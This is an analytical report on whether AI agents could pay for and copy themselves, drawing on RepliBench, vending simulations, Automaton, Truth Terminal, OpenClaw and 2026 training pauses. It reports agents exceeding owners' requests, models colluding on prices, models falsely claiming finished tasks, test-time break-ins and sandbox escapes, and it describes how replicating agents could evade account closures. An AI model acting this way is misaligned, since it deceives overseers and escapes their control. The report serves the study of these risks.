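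An agent can copy itself in two ways that differ greatly in cost. An agent built with software such as OpenClaw consists largely of instructions, notes and small programs, and its model often runs on another company's servers. To copy itself, it only has to put those files on another machine and give the new agent access to a model. The second way is to copy the model's weights too and run its own copy of the model.

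| | Copying instructions and memory | Copying the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the copy | Usually small enough to email | Up to several terabytes for the largest models |
| What the copy needs | A cheap server and an account with a model provider | Processors with enough memory to hold the model |
| Who can stop it | The model provider, by closing the account | Whoever controls the hardware, or the police |
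| How it could carry on | Open another account, or switch to another model | Move to other hardware |

A machine with eight processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, can hold 0.64 terabytes. A model whose weights take up 5 terabytes would therefore need at least eight such machines, and more like ten to leave enough memory to run it. At an illustrative $2 per processor per hour, ten machines cost $3,840 a day. If they could run 300 agents at once, each agent's share would be about $13 a day, not much more than the $10 in the earlier example. But the first agent to move there would have to pay the full $3,840 a day until the others started earning. Smaller models need less hardware but are usually less capable.

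Copying a prompt avoids this expense, so such agents could begin to multiply with very little money. But they would depend on a company that can see their requests and cut them off. A provider that found one agent could search for accounts with similar instructions and close them together, which would raise d for all the related agents at once. An agent could switch to another provider or fall back on an open-weight model, if that model was good enough to keep it profitable.

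Closing accounts doesn't stop an agent that runs its own copy of the model. Developers can protect unreleased weights from theft, but they can't recall weights they have published. The remaining controls are on the hardware, where cloud companies can check who rents large clusters and look for unusual workloads, and the authorities can seize machines. An agent that needs ten expensive machines to run its own copy is easier to trace than one that needs only a cheap server because it uses the developer's copy.

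### Testing the steps separately

AISI built a set of tests to measure how close models are to copying themselves. AISI's *RepliBench* breaks replication down into four components, with 20 evaluations in all. When AISI published the tests in 2025, it had tried them on seven leading models:

| Component | Example of a task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Models struggled against the more realistic defences |
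| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider | Strong at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to hand over money; complete failure at identity checks |
| Replicating onto computers | Install a copy on another machine that can then copy itself | Models struggled |
| Persistence | Keep control of a network of machines | Models struggled to set up lasting deployments from scratch |

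The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. A 50 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts means a chance of only about 7 per cent on each attempt. That may be enough to rent a server if the agent can keep retrying, but an agent that sets off a security alarm the first time it tries to steal weights may not get nine more attempts.

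Scores later rose quickly. AISI reports that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to machines. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time.

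That judgement came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke AISI's trend in hacking, and hacking skill would help an agent steal weights and keep control of machines. The original tests may also have understated what models could do, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others claimed to have finished without doing anything. But the tasks were simplified and used imitations of real services where possible, so a high score wouldn't show that an agent could copy itself on the open internet.

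AISI intended low scores to be the more informative result. A model that fails any component probably can't replicate, whereas a model that can perform each one separately might still fail to combine them. But which components an agent needs depends on its surroundings. An agent that copies only its prompt doesn't need to obtain model weights. It also doesn't need to forge an identity document if a person lends it an account or a company sells computing power without asking who is buying.

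### Agents in charge of a shop

RepliBench doesn't measure whether an agent can earn a steady income, so its results provide little evidence about r. Experiments in which agents run small businesses come closer. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created the best-known simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. Its score is the average of five runs.

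*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance of the three competing models, $11,182. That is about $31 a day over the simulated year, counting any starting money as earnings. A run involves many millions of tokens. If it used 100 million at an average of $10 per million, the model would cost $1,000 to run, and Opus 5 would have covered that easily. But its customers were simulated, and real ones may be harder to find and keep.

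The competition also illustrates the critics' point about prices. The models began to coordinate when they learnt that their machines would stand on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Collusion could protect the agents' profits, but each agent gains by undercutting the others. A cartel would be even harder to maintain in a large population than among three agents. Results also vary between models. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, says that Claude Fable 5 underperformed in the simulation and formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs.

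In the first phase of a test with real goods and real money, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, which they called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers but lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling metal cubes below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* concluded that the company "would not hire Claudius" to run vending machines.

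Results had improved by December 2025, when *Project Vend: Phase two* (Anthropic, 2025) described newer models running vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin had mostly disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of this to better tools and to procedures that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it was added, but refunds tripled, and it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

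These results don't show that Claudius could have covered its own costs. People delivered the goods and stocked the shelves, and they approved purchases because Claudius had no access to a payment system. They also stepped in when it made bad decisions. It offered to hire a security guard at well below California's minimum wage, and it was ready to sign an onion contract banned by a 1958 US law until a member of staff intervened. The business also had curious customers who worked for Anthropic, which ran the experiment. Anthropic reports profits from sales but doesn't compare them with the cost of running the models or the staff time spent helping them, so the project measured part of r in the formula and left out much of c.

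The outside evidence since then is thinner. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, an Andon Labs agent managing a physical shop, had made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on one event in return for publicity. The sales show that an agent can find paying customers, but whether the shop made a profit depends on what the stock, rent, staff and model cost.

### An agent built to earn its keep

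In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen and his project Conway Research released an agent designed around this loop. The project's description, *Automaton*, presents it as the first AI able to support itself, copy itself and improve without human involvement. It complains that the most intelligent system ever built can't buy a $5 server. The project's rule for agents is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing," as quoted in COAI Research's *Position*, which criticizes the project as part of a gradual loss of human influence.

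Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, explains that the program starts up at set intervals, looks for work and checks its cryptocurrency balance. It cuts its spending when the balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It buys servers and access to models from Conway Cloud, a marketplace that is run by the same project and requires no account, registration or proof of identity. The agent pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar.

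Payments go through x402, a standard named after a "payment required" code that has been available to websites since the 1990s but that few ever used. A server replies to the agent's request with a price, the agent sends the money, and the server supplies what the agent requested. Christopher points out that agents' wallets, x402 and the regular wake-up already existed, and that Conway's contribution was to combine them. If Conway Cloud works as described, it also removes the identity check that every model failed in RepliBench. But if the marketplace resells servers or models from other companies, those companies could still cut it off. Christopher considered its ability to work at any meaningful scale unverified.

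Most of Wen's evidence of success is about activity. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he said thousands of agents were repeatedly checking the code-sharing site GitHub for new versions of the program. The checks show that copies are running, but not who started them or whether any make money. He also said he was adding server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents were using them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards.

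Those credits are evidence against the claim that the agents were supporting themselves, at least as a group. If someone gives each agent a subsidy of u dollars a day, the growth formula becomes:

g = (r + u − c)/s − d

Agents that earn nothing but receive $12 a day in credits multiply as fast as agents that earn $12 a day from customers. A rising number of agents, or of wallets registered to them, therefore doesn't show whether they are profitable without accounts that separate customers' payments from money that the developer or the agents' owners put in. Automaton might need such a subsidy only at the start, as many new businesses do. Its accounts would then matter even more, because they would show whether the subsidy per agent was falling.

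Wen was vague about what earns money. He mentioned betting on prediction markets and selling online software, and said that agents with a profitable method had the same reason as human traders to keep it secret. This could explain why he didn't describe the methods, but he could have published total income, costs and subsidies without revealing them. There don't appear to be any such accounts, or any independent record of an Automaton paying for a copy from its own earnings. One well-documented case of this would be better evidence than thousands of running copies. Wen expects most agents to fail and a few to do very well.

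Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the project within days. ForkLog quotes him arguing that increasing the "feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world. He wrote that for now it produces "slop" instead of solving useful problems for people, and that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, it would raise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity. Christopher adds that Buterin wants Ethereum to provide guardrails for agents. According to Christopher, the software executive Nader Dabit replied that cryptocurrency has advanced through strange experiments whose value nobody understood at first. Christopher favours running more such experiments in controlled settings.

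Buterin's first point also suggests that the independence Automaton advertises may reduce the income its agents need to survive, because an agent that hears less from people is less likely to make something they will pay for. Fraud and speculation depend less on satisfied customers, so an agent whose only aim is to keep its wallet above zero has a reason to turn to them when honest work doesn't pay. This is a prediction based on the incentive, and no one has published a count of how often Automatons actually do this.

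Automaton also differs from most of the agents that took keys, tokens or access to finish a task. Its developer made survival its goal, so it is designed to keep seeking money, which those agents showed little sign of doing. If it spreads, the cause will not be that people were surprised it tried.

### No documented case of self-funded growth

Nobody appears to have published accounts showing that an agent funded its own growth. Such accounts would have to show that payments from customers covered the agent's model, its servers and any human help, and that the surplus paid for a copy that also became profitable.

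The closest claim to an agent paying for its own spread comes from EigenCloud, a company with a commercial interest in the claim. Its *From wallet to company* says that Sovra, a cartoonist agent the company built, keeps its own secrets, grows its funds and reinvests its revenue without human intervention. Confirming this would require independent accounts, and an agent that reinvests in its own business has not necessarily paid for a second agent. Other experiments have let agents issue cryptocurrency tokens to raise money for themselves and their copies. That can pay for real growth, but the money comes from people speculating on the agents and may stop when those people lose interest.

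The lack of proof that agents can pay for their own spread is less conclusive than it would be for an ordinary product, because owners may keep successes secret. Someone with a profitable agent might prefer to run more copies quietly, and a criminal certainly would. In both cases the owner could keep control and collect the profits, so more agents would be running without any of them being independent. Agents can spread quickly without being able to support themselves, as long as people are willing to pay to run them.

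## Whether surprising agents attract users, money and imitators

People may decide to pay for more agents because one of them did something startling. Each step of this route, from the startling act to lasting use, can happen without leading to the next, so each needs its own evidence:

| Step | What someone would have to observe | What is easily mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent does something its owner didn't plan | Logs showing that nobody chose the action for it | A screenshot of a post that a person picked out |
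| The story brings in users or money | A jump in use after the story that similar products don't share | Token prices, bookmarks, registered accounts |
| Rivals copy the product | Company plans that changed because of the episode | A similar product already in development |
| The new users stay | People still using the agent months later | Total installations to date |

### The chatbot that became a millionaire

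Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose posts inspired a cryptocurrency token, is the best-known case of a surprising agent attracting money. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* traces it to March 2024, when the AI researcher Andy Ayrey set two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talking to each other and published the conversations. The models invented a mock religion based on an obscene internet image. Ayrey wrote a paper about the religion with Claude, then fine-tuned an open-weight Llama model on similar material. He named the new model Truth Terminal and gave it an X account in June.

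The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came across the account in July, when, as Ayrey recalls, it had about 40 followers. Andreessen asked what it would do with some money, and it listed plans that included a film and a cryptocurrency. He then sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet Ayrey controlled. The bot already planned to launch a token when Andreessen made the offer, although *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) says the grant sparked that ambition. Somebody else created the token that made the bot famous.

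On 10 October Truth Terminal posted about an invented species, Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, an X user told the bot about a new token of the same name, GOAT. An anonymous person had created the token on Pump.fun, a website for launching tokens. Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token, and it replied yes 12 minutes later. Another user asked for a wallet address to send the bot some GOAT, and it gave one.

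*The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar 2024) reports that the bot's 1.93 million tokens were worth $1 million after the price soared to $0.52. Ayrey reported holding another 1.25 million himself. The two holdings made up about 0.3 per cent of the supply, and Blockworks reports that all of it came as gifts. The donors may have wanted publicity. Blockworks compares the bot's wallet to a billboard, because anyone promoting a token could send some there and expect people watching the wallet to notice the token's name.

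Daily Dot reports that the story took off through a post by an X account called AISafetyMemes, which said that an AI agent had spawned a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. That was the market value of all GOAT tokens, and the bot's own share was worth about $300,000. Buyers had not necessarily put in $150 million either. If someone pays $150 for 1,000 tokens out of a billion, the market value becomes $150 million, although the buyer has spent only $150.

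Accounts differ on how much Ayrey controlled the posts. Blockworks says that he approved them and speculates that he nudged the bot towards Andreessen. Lazar says that the bot could post freely, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. In his interview with CIP, Ayrey said that he selected among the model's possible continuations and favoured novel ones. In all of these accounts, Ayrey had some control over what reached the public, and the bot could move money only through him.

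Buyers still cared whether an AI had written the posts. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* reports that the tokens the bot had endorsed fell by double-digit percentages when a spelling mistake led some to suspect a human author. Ayrey replied that language models make typing errors too, and promised not to trade on his inside knowledge. The price later recovered. The joke would have been the same if a person had written it, so the drop is the best evidence in the case that the strangeness of an AI author attracted money.

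### A warning about AI or a story about cryptocurrency

The episode can be read as an early warning. In the strongest version of this reading, an AI with the fixed aim of spreading its joke religion won over an audience and got people to give it resources. In support, the bot had talked about the religion for months before the token existed, and it endorsed the token before the price rose. On 21 October it endorsed another token, which then rose by about 30 per cent within hours. Ayrey also told CIP that the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf.

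Lazar's warning applies even if the bot planned nothing. He acknowledges that people were involved throughout, and attributes part of the rise to Truth Terminal, another chatbot called Fi and swarms of token-promoting bots triggering one another. He worries that nobody can predict such interactions by studying one agent at a time, and expects later agents to have owners with worse intentions than Ayrey's. He opposes a general ban and would rather learn from small shocks like this one where economic institutions need strengthening.

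On a sceptical reading, the episode is much better evidence about cryptocurrency culture than about AI. An unrelated person made the token, the bot earned nothing by trading, and its wealth came from gifts by people who found it funny or wanted publicity. Speculators had already made fortunes from tokens that had nothing to do with AI, such as those based on a picture of a dog.

The sceptics are right about how the bot got its money. The events could have happened without the model planning them, and a person acted first at two important points, creating the token and asking the bot about endorsing it. Lazar's point still holds, because a program that could only write text did influence what thousands of people bought. However, neither reading shows that the episode spread AI, because someone who buys GOAT owns a token and doesn't run a model or pay for anyone else to run one.

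Some of the money might have paid for AI later. Coinlive quotes Ayrey's announcement that he had set up a foundation in early 2025 to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property and eventually make the bot independent. In January 2025 the bot's side sold part of its holding of another joke token, Fartcoin, to a private buyer, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. Part of the proceeds went into more GOAT. Ayrey said that the foundation could afford to hire staff, make grants and buy graphics processors. That doesn't show that it bought any processors, but if it did, money attracted by a surprising agent would have paid for a small amount of additional computing power.

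GOAT peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, 38 days after its launch, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus*. By August 2026, Delta's *Goatseus Maximus* listed it at $0.0138, 99 per cent lower. The 1.93 million tokens that had made the bot a millionaire would have been worth about $2.6 million at the peak and $27,000 in August 2026. If the foundation had depended on GOAT to rent computers, it could have rented about a hundredth as many in August 2026 as at the peak.

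### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is a better test, because people who responded to it could run an agent themselves. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version as Warelay on 24 November 2025, and renamed it several times before settling on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026), an enthusiastic account from the United Nations University's Campus Computing Centre, describes a program that runs continuously on the user's own machine and takes instructions through messaging services such as WhatsApp. It can read files, send email, control a web browser and run commands. Every 30 minutes it also reads a checklist and decides whether anything needs doing, so it can act without a new request.

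Some of the stories that spread with OpenClaw described useful work. One user's agent reportedly negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while he slept. In others, agents went further than their owners had asked. One sent a legal reply to an insurer that had refused a claim, and another created a dating profile for its owner and began screening matches. The centre gives no names or logs for these stories, so they are evidence of what people were hearing about OpenClaw, but some details may be untrue.

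OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars on GitHub in 72 hours and had 247,000 by March 2026. A star is a bookmark that takes one click and doesn't require installing anything, so the stars are evidence that the project attracted attention extremely fast, but not of how many people let it run their affairs. The centre also says that OpenClaw had reached millions of ordinary machines, but doesn't give a source or a count of active users.

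Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January. Matt Schlicht built it with the help of a language model. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post, and owners registered their agents by posting on X. Within days Clark described agents on the site discussing whether to treat Claude as a god, how it felt to switch underlying models, and security holes in OpenClaw. He compared Moltbook to the Wright brothers' first flight because it had tens of thousands of agents, while earlier demonstrations had involved tens or hundreds.

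That number is hard to interpret. Moltbook at first had no way to check that an agent had written a post, and it didn't add a test to keep humans out until February. A person could have posted as an agent or told an agent what to write. People posting as a joke had the most reason to write the most newsworthy posts, in which agents seemed to reflect on their own existence. The number of accounts also differs from the number of people who had adopted agents. If 500 enthusiasts each ran 100 accounts, the forum's 50,000 "agents" would represent only 500 people, all of whom probably used AI already.

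Moltbook also attracted money. A token called MOLT, launched alongside the forum, rose by more than 1,800 per cent within 24 hours, and rose faster after Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on X. As with GOAT, people could bet on the excitement without running an agent.

OpenClaw's security problems became public at about the same time. In January researchers disclosed a flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that let a malicious link steal a user's credentials and run commands on the user's machine. Cisco's researchers showed that a third-party add-on could send out a user's data without the user noticing. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who could not use a command line. The number of stars kept growing until at least March, so these warnings did not end interest in the project. They may have slowed it, and nothing suggests that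 they increased it.

### What other companies copied

Large companies responded quickly. OpenAI hired Steinberger, and a foundation took on OpenClaw's development with him. Meta bought Moltbook and added it to its AI division's services. By March 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA had announced NemoClaw, security software for OpenClaw and other agents. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "every company needs a Claw strategy". In the same month Tencent announced products built on OpenClaw that worked with WeChat, its messaging service, and local governments in Shenzhen and other Chinese manufacturing centres drafted measures to build industries around OpenClaw. That same week, China's central government moved to restrict OpenClaw's use in state agencies and state-owned companies.

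These responses support the claim about imitators better than anything in the Truth Terminal case, because the companies named or bought what they were responding to. NVIDIA and Tencent announced products about two months after OpenClaw took its final name. Both also had ordinary commercial reasons to release them. NVIDIA gives NemoClaw away, but it earns more from its chips when people run more agents. Tencent already had the messaging service that a WeChat agent needs. Either company might have released something similar later in the year without OpenClaw, in which case OpenClaw affected only the timing and the name.

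The companies' choices of what to build also help separate the appeal of a useful ability from the appeal of misbehaviour. They adopted the agent that is always running and takes orders by text message, but didn't advertise agents that create dating profiles unasked. NVIDIA contributed a way to confine agents, and the security firms Adversa AI, Cisco and Astrix Security released tools to check, protect or detect OpenClaw installations. In this case the agents' misbehaviour created a market for controls. That market could still help AI spread, because a firm that has refused to let staff use an agent may agree once it can buy a tool to contain it, though it would be adopting the agent despite its surprises.

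Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, released gstack, a set of commands that make Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code take on roles such as engineering manager or security officer. He explained this imitation by citing Steinberger, who had built such a popular project almost alone with the help of AI agents. Tan was therefore impressed by how much ordinary programming one person could get done, not by anything an agent had done unasked.

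None of this shows that a developer released a new model early because a rival's model had shown a surprising ability. Competition could have that effect, and the possibility is central to Hendrycks's argument that rivalry weakens safety measures. Showing that it happened would require a planned release date set before the rival's announcement, an earlier actual date, and a document or statement linking the change to the announcement. Release dates alone aren't enough. A large model takes months to train and test, so a company that releases one three weeks after a rival must have started long before. At most, the company could have responded by bringing forward the final step, perhaps by cutting testing short.

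Even if a company had clearly brought a release forward, that would not show that a model's misbehaviour was the reason. Suppose a model finds security flaws that no earlier model could find, and then attacks a company outside its test. Rivals may hurry to match its skill because customers will pay for it. To attribute the hurry to the attack, we would want evidence that rivals react less to an equally skilled model that stays within its limits. OpenClaw allows only a rough version of that comparison, and in that case companies copied what was useful about it.

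### Agents that do the expected work

Coding assistants are the natural comparison. A programmer who installs one expects it to write and correct code, and keeps it if it does this well. If such tools attract people as fast as the startling ones do, surprise isn't needed to explain the interest. UNU Campus Computing Centre gives early counts of stars for gstack and for Paperclip, a program that organises several agents like the staff of a company, with budgets and reporting lines:

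| Project | Stars | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 60,000 | 3 days | 20,000 |
| gstack | 29,000 | 6 days | 4,800 |
| Paperclip | 14,200 | First week | 2,000 |

OpenClaw grew about four times as fast as gstack, but surprise may not be the reason. The OpenClaw figures appear to cover its fastest three days, some weeks after it was first published, and all three projects do different things. Gstack also had a famous author and arrived after OpenClaw had made agents fashionable. The comparison does show that a tool for routine programming can attract tens of thousands of people within a week without any reports of it doing something alarming.

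OpenClaw may also have become popular because it was easy to use. Earlier software for building agents required users to write code, but people could instruct OpenClaw in a chat window. An agent that did exactly as it was told would have been just as easy to use. Installation dates could help separate the two causes. If surprise drove installations, they should have jumped more after stories like the one about the dating profile than after equally widespread stories about useful work, such as the one about the car. Daily counts of active users for OpenClaw and similar tools would be enough for a first attempt, but no such counts appear to be public.

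Those counts would also show whether attention lasted. Suppose a news story leads 100,000 people to install an agent, and 5 per cent of them, or 5,000, still use it three months later. A coding assistant that gains 1,000 users a week and keeps 80 per cent of them would have 9,600 after twelve weeks, almost twice as many, despite far fewer installations.

GOAT lost nearly all its value, but a token's price mainly reflects what speculators expect other speculators to pay. OpenClaw lasted longer by the limited measures available. Its developers released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, and Moltbook was still running under Meta that autumn. OpenClaw's continued development suggests that it remained useful after it stopped being news, but doesn't prove that people kept using it.

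Attention may have helped make OpenClaw more useful. By March 2026 volunteers had written more than 13,700 add-ons for it, for jobs such as checking in for flights and updating customer records. A less famous project would probably have attracted fewer. Someone who installed OpenClaw in the summer to check in for a flight might have relied on an add-on whose author came to the project because of stories like the one about the dating profile, even if the user had never heard that story.

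## How unexpected behaviour delays or restricts releases

Surprising behaviour by an agent can also lead its developer to delay or restrict models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training, kept models from the public or limited what customers could do with them. Some of these decisions followed rules the companies had written in advance, while others were reactions to something an agent had just done.

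### From a test score to a restriction

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the company's rules for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. For each area, OpenAI describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the High capability threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent.

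A model can reach Critical for hacking in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Before OpenAI releases a model, it runs automated tests. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. A group of senior staff reviews the results and can ask outside experts to investigate further. If the group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, it judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A model that crosses the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that crosses the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt development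 of a Critical model until it had specified what those safeguards should be.

The testers use the model's strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out an ability. A score just below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to release.

These thresholds measure ability rather than conduct, so a model already rated High that breaks into another company has not necessarily crossed a new one. The framework requires protection against misaligned models, but generally only once a model is rated High or Critical. OpenAI also sets thresholds only for abilities it can measure.

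### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the test results were a few days old and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

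OpenAI acted because it couldn't show that Astra lacked the ability, though it had not established that Astra had it. Suppose restricting a model loses a developer 1 unit of value, and releasing a dangerous model without restrictions does 20 units of damage. Restricting the model is then worthwhile whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 5 per cent. A developer with excellent tests might put that chance at 1 per cent for one model and 99 per cent for another, and restrict only the second. If its tests were poor, it might estimate 30 per cent for both and restrict both. A cautious developer that predicts poorly will therefore impose more restrictions, many of them unnecessary.

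Misjudging when an ability will arrive also causes delay, even when the developer is right about the danger. Suppose new safeguards take eight weeks to build, and a developer expects to need them in November, so it plans to start building them in September. If the ability arrives at the beginning of August, work on the model has to wait eight weeks while the developer builds the safeguards. A correct forecast would have avoided the wait.

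Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. It had defined the Critical threshold for hacking well in advance, and in April 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached that threshold. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, 11 days after its announcement about Astra. It had released the first model it treated as High in hacking only that February.

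OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate work with experts, it took control of a computer through a well-defended web browser, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

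The precaution of 7 August therefore turned out to be justified. A single case can't show how often such precautions would be false alarms.

OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. When it released the model in September, it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt other customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may have to review a flagged action before the agent continues. If a company runs Astra through its own software, a flagged action stops the task.

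### The pauses, limits and shelved release of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face had already led OpenAI to slow down. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from doing research in which they could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes the company's 7 August announcement as one of the first times a developer publicly held back a model's development over security.

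OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training and internal use on 1 October. During the pause, the company set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

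Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights.

| Case | Trigger | Measure | Length | What followed |
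|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Hacking ability | Access for selected organisations only | February to June | Later Mythos models, including Mythos 5.2 in November |
| Reinforcement learning at OpenAI | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating | Pause for the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
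| OpenAI's largest planned run | The same | Hold until the company had set new safety requirements | Until 28 August | The run restarted, but some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
| Testing and training at Anthropic | Break-ins by its models during tests | Halt to external hacking evaluations and pause in riskier training environments | Several weeks | Claude Opus 5.5 released on 22 September |
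| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical hacking ability | Delays to development and release, then limits on hacking functions | Several weeks, with limits continuing after release | Release in September |
| OpenAI's most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | Pause in training, evaluation and internal use with tools | 11 days | Training resumed without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests | Planned October release shelved | Open-ended | AISI later tested a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra |
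| Anthropic's next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident | Pretraining postponed | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research continued |

The exact length of OpenAI's first slowdown is unclear. The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing* reports that the company didn't answer questions about when the two weeks began. The largest run was still on hold on 18 August, so it waited at least ten more days.

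### Surprising abilities and surprising behaviour

Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra were restricted because of their capabilities, while the September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra resulted from models' behaviour. OpenAI cites both capabilities and behaviour as reasons for its August slowdown, so outsiders cannot tell how long it would have lasted if Hugging Face had been the only concern.

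OpenAI's two GPT models of the summer help to separate the effects of ability and behaviour on restrictions, because the more capable hacker behaved better in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI made decoy targets out of the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and recorded whether a model went after the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but gave it stronger safeguards than Sol because it was better at hacking. AISI's tests ranked the two models' conduct the other way round, but OpenAI based its decision on its own results.

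Surprising behaviour can also defeat safeguards that seemed good enough. OpenAI describes a model that often kept trying when it reached the limits of its restricted environment, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. If each attempt to escape had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a model that tried 200 times would have about an 87 per cent chance of escaping. A developer could therefore overestimate how secure the environment is even if it had judged the model's abilities correctly.

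A developer worried about how customers might use a capability can filter requests or choose its customers carefully. Neither measure helps much if the agent itself goes beyond its instructions, because it may do so even when a trusted employee is using it. When OpenAI's agents misbehaved, the company isolated them more strongly, monitored them more and trained them further to respect limits.

This may explain why misconduct mostly delayed training and testing in 2026, while dangerous ability mostly restricted releases. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest exception. OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that its customer safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack gave OpenAI more reason to change its internal testing than to withdraw models already on sale.

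### How much time the delays cost

When a developer delays a model's release, its staff may still use the model to build the next one. A delay in training postpones the next model too, unless the developer makes up the time.

Doubling times give a rough idea of the size of these effects. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, an 11-day pause in all progress would leave that length about 6 per cent shorter than it would otherwise have been, and a six-week pause would leave it about a fifth shorter. Customers who waited four months for a model would be one doubling behind. The two training delays probably had a smaller effect than this, because some research continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research would offset part, but by no means all, of Anthropic's six-week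 delay.

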